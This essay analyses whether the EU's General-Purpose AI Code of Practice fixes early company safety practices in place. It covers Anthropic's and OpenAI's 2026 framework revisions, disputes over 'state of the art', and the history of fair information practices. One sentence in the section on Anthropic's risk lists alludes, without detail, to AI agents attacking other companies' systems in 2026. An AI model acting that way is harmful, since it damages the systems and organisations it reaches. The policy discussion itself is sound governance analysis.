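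The comparison also does not show whether the Code drew on company practices or companies drew on the Code. The independent experts whom the EU AI Office chose to write the third draft listed industry best practice among their influences, so some overlap was to be expected. But several companies published their frameworks in early 2025, when two earlier drafts of the Code were already public, so some of the precedents may have been preparations for the law.

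Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy supports Wildeford's argument and shows how long a trial can take. In its review of two and a half years under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy pushed it to develop classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with chemical or biological weapons. It switched on these safeguards in May 2025 and found that they were feasible at reasonable cost.

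The capability thresholds worked less well, and Anthropic found them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are not good enough to show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous. Stronger models also become available before such studies finish.

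The Code made capability tiers compulsory for its signatories in July 2025. Anthropic, the first company to publish such a policy, reported this problem seven months later. The EU therefore codified the method before the trial had produced one of its most useful results. Companies could still be reporting new problems in 2030, so the timing alone doesn't show that the EU should have waited. It would be better to let companies meet the requirement in another way if they can show that the tiers do not work for a particular risk. The Code allows this for every risk except the four it specifies.

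### The clauses meant to keep the rules current

According to the think tank interface, the AI Act is deliberately broad because more specific rules could have become obsolete before they took effect. The Code was supposed to supply detail that could change faster than a law or formal standard, and its drafters included several clauses to keep that detail up to date.

The most important protection against fixing early practices in place is the requirement to use the "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. Under this definition, a company can't rely on a 2023 test once researchers have developed a clearly better one. But *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes the Commission's request to European standards bodies for technical standards on AI, where the phrase means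 accepted good practice. It has the same meaning in the Commission's guidance on watermarking.

This difference could matter a great deal once a harmonised standard is available, because companies can rely on the Code only until then. Only the standard carries a legal presumption of compliance. If the standards bodies apply the Commission's definition to general-purpose models, companies could move from a duty to work at the forefront to a duty to follow accepted practice, and get better legal protection for doing so. However, the Commission wrote its request with high-risk systems in mind, and it may word a request for general-purpose models differently.

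Another clause of the Code recognizes alternative methods. If a company shows that one achieves "equal or superior safety or security outcomes", others should consider adopting it. The clause applies only to alternatives that are also more efficient, so on a strict reading it excludes a method that is safer but more expensive. The Code's definition of "appropriate" partly makes up for this, because it includes methods that go beyond the state of the art.

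A signatory must also update its report on a model if better evaluation methods suggest that its earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, and it must bring forward the yearly review of its framework if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. These duties are probably the most practical protection against outdated tests, but they rely on the company to notice that its earlier conclusions were wrong.

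The Code also calls for its measures to be interpreted according to their purpose, because AI develops so quickly. In LawAI's analysis of the Hugging Face break-in, Herbosch cites this clause to support a broad reading of the duty to report incidents. Such readings can extend existing wording to new events. They also make it harder to predict how the Code will be applied, so cautious companies may fall back on the methods it lists.

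Finally, the Code itself can change. Dastra, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Code is due for review at least every two years, which would mean by July 2027. It also reports that the AI Office is expected to propose a quicker way to update the Code. The AI Act, however, only requires the office to encourage reviews "as appropriate". There is some precedent for useful revisions. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* recounts that critics faulted the EU's 2018 code on disinformation for having no enforcement, and that a stronger version followed in 2022. The EU later gave such codes a formal role in its Digital Services Act.

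Between reviews, the signatories meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, they discussed how to carry out specific safety measures, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The taskforce can adjust how companies apply the Code without changing its text. But its members are the companies that have to comply, so it is poorly suited to judge whether their methods are good enough.

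### Who decides what is state of the art?

The Code's definitions may be circular. They define "state of the art" as something beyond best practice, and best practice as whatever providers accept as best. Providers therefore seem to control the baseline for measuring progress under the law.

Suppose six companies all test for biological risk with a cheap set of questions, and university researchers develop a laboratory study that gives much better answers at fifty times the cost. The companies would have good reason not to accept the study as best practice, and if the law required only best practice, they could avoid having to use it for as long as they agreed with each other. The state-of-the-art standard is harder to block because it also refers to the forefront of research, which includes university work. The definition is therefore not fully circular, but it does not say who decides whether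 the study belongs at the forefront.

*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) examines this gap. The memo, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in April, points out that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to identify the state of the art, settle competing claims or decide when expectations should change. Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote the memo, was a vice-chair of a working group that drafted the Code.

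Their answer is to take the decision away from the companies. A companion article, The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), explains that if the standard is to go beyond best practice, providers' acceptance cannot be what validates it. Anyone could propose a method, including academics and civil society groups, and support it with peer review, independent reproduction or the structured judgement of experts. The method would then have to meet three criteria drawn from EU law:

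- **Availability:** companies can actually use it, even if its inventors keep some details secret for security reasons.
- **Proportionality:** it offers the best balance of effectiveness and burden. Where the risk is high or uncertain, a heavier burden is justified.
- **Verifiability:** outsiders can check the claims made for it.

The AI Office would look for gaps in current methods, collect evidence and announce when a new method had become the state of the art. The Commission's scientific panel would help with disputed claims. Eder and colleagues also want the office to keep a register of current methods.

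In the example, the laboratory study would meet the criteria of availability and verifiability, so the argument would be about proportionality. The companies would say that fifty times the cost is too much, and the researchers would reply that the cheap test cannot rule out a catastrophe. The proposal moves this dispute, without settling it, to a public authority that has to hear both sides.

Once the AI Office lists a method in the register, companies will treat it as the safe choice, which again locks in the listed methods. The register would still be an improvement, because it is much easier to amend than a code or a statute. But the office must have the staff to keep it current, since an out-of-date official register could be worse than having none.

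A company that invents a better but more expensive test also has a reason to keep quiet about it, because disclosing it may raise the legal standard the company has to meet. Accepting proposals from anyone helps, because academics and independent evaluators don't have that incentive. It helps less with methods that only a developer can try, such as tests on a model still in training.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in 2026

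The law has not stopped Anthropic from revising its safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and five more between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The last five all appeared within twelve months of the Code's publication, though the number of versions does not show that they are improvements.

Version 3.0, in February, made the largest changes. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It also turned some future safeguards, including protection of model weights at RAND's SL4 security level, into recommendations for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding.

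Anthropic blames the ambiguity of its thresholds, the political climate and requirements that no company could meet alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The law did not prevent the main change, and it did not prompt it either, since none of these reasons is a legal duty.

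California's SB 53 affected how Anthropic organises its promises. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. With this arrangement, a company can experiment in its voluntary policy without breaching its compliance framework. It also has a reason to put only what the law requires in the framework, because regulators can enforce it.

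The effect is clearest in the lists of risks. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations, without explaining why. The compliance framework, as Anthropic announced it, covers all three. The EU's Code and California's law both require developers to consider these risks, so the law seems to have kept them in Anthropic's formal assessments after the voluntary policy dropped them. Keeping cyber operations on the list was right, given what AI agents did to other companies' systems in 2026.

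The EU rules also keep a version of the pause commitment, which Anthropic has withdrawn from its own policy. As a signatory of the Code, the company must still determine that a model's systemic risks are acceptable before going ahead, but it sets its own criteria for what is acceptable.

OpenAI made a simpler change. In May 2026 it published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says explains how its practices align with requirements including California's law and the EU's Code (OpenAI 2026). It says its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks. The new framework uses "systemic" risk for the dangers covered by either law, and OpenAI promises updates as regulatory requirements change. The law prompted the new document, but OpenAI presents the underlying approach as its own.

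Both companies have therefore added a legal layer to a voluntary policy. This is some evidence that the law does not generally fix early practices in place, but all of these revisions came before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules. A company may be less willing to depart from the Code once it has seen another company fined.

### What happened to the fair information practices of 1973

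Data protection offers a much longer test of what happens when early American practices enter European law. In July 1973, an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed a code of fair information practices for computerised records. Under the code, nobody would be allowed to keep secret databases about people. People would be able to find out what a record about them contains and how an organisation uses it, correct mistakes, and prevent new uses of their information without their consent. Organisations would have to make sure their data are reliable and guard against misuse.

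Congress applied much of this to federal agencies in the Privacy Act of 1974. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted eight related principles in its privacy guidelines of 1980. The EU's data protection directive of 1995 made similar principles binding on its member states, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018. Some of the ideas also came from Europe. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection law in 1970, and Sweden passed one two months before the American committee reported.

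| | US committee, 1973 | OECD, 1980 | EU directive, 1995 | GDPR, from 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | People can find out about records and their use | General policy of openness | Organisations must inform people | Organisations must inform people in more detail |
| Consent | For new uses | For collection "where appropriate", and for new uses the law does not authorise | One of six legal grounds | One of six legal grounds, with stricter conditions |
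| Notifying a regulator before processing data | Absent | Absent | Required, with exceptions | General duty removed |
| Reporting data breaches | Absent | Absent | Absent | Normally within 72 hours |
| Independent regulator | Considered and rejected | Not required | Required | Required, with much larger fines |

Notice and consent lasted 45 years, though their legal role changed. They were designed for a world with a few large computers, where a person might deal with a handful of record-keepers. In 2008, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University estimated that an American internet user would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. European lawmakers knew about this kind of problem when they wrote the GDPR, but they kept the basic approach and tightened the rules, for example by ruling out pre-ticked boxes.

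The idea had begun as advice to a government department, but by then it was very hard to remove. Companies had built their websites and contracts around notices and consent forms. The EU had also written consent, access and correction into its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is close to a constitution and has had the same legal force as the EU's treaties since 2009.

The more concrete requirements did change. Lawmakers dropped the general duty to notify regulators about data processing, but only after more than twenty years. A recital in the GDPR explains that the duty created paperwork without always improving protection. Lawmakers also added a duty to report breaches, which California had pioneered in a 2002 law.

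This precedent suggests that the general ideas in the AI rules are the most likely to last, such as having each company write its own safety framework and judge its models against tiers it has defined. Like notice and consent, these ideas are flexible, fairly cheap for companies to adopt, and easy to build an industry around. Specific tests and security tools are more likely to change. One precedent can't prove this, and the Code is easier to revise than a directive, but twenty years would be far too long to keep an ineffective AI safeguard.

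### When flexible duties weaken

Flexibility also has a drawback, because a clause that lets a company adopt a better method can also let it argue for a worse one, particularly if the regulator cannot easily tell the difference. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticizes the Code for giving too little practical guidance on turning its requirements into effective risk management. On that view, the danger is that companies will follow the Code on paper but change very little, which is nearly the opposite of lock-in.

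Best practice can also get worse. The Code defines it by what providers accept "at any given point in time", which can be less than they accepted the year before. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If several did, they could tell the AI Office that providers no longer think a company should adopt SL4 security, for example, on its own. A change in voluntary policies would then lower part of the legal standard.

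The state-of-the-art requirement limits how far the industry can weaken its practices, because research remains available after companies stop using it. The requirement applies most clearly to evaluations, risk modelling and the framework itself. For security, the Code calls for "appropriate" measures that meet the company's own goal, so it would be harder to stop companies from weakening their security together.

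Companies can also leave a code. Twitter, now X, left the EU's disinformation code in 2023, a year after the stronger version came out. A company that leaves the AI Code would still have to meet the duties in Article 55, but it would no longer be committed to the Code's detailed measures, including the condition for going ahead with a model.

When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it praised California's law for preventing companies from "quietly" abandoning their commitments. Two months later it openly dropped its pause commitment, with a long explanation. Even if that commitment had been in the compliance framework, the law would have allowed Anthropic to drop it as long as it published the new version and its reasons. Public explanation is useful, since Williams and Freund could examine the reasons and found some convincing, but it does not stop companies from weakening their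 protections.

So far, there is more evidence of commitments weakening than of the law blocking better methods. Setting a minimum that companies cannot lower addresses the weakening, and letting them choose how to meet it keeps the law from locking in early methods. The Code's security rules do both. They require a company to be able to stop at least an attack by ten professionals with up to €1 million, but let it replace most of the listed defences with others that work as well. Similar minimums for evaluations would be harder to write because there is no agreed measure of how good a test is. Even the security minimum will need regular revision, since €1 million buys a more powerful attack as AI agents become cheaper or more capable.
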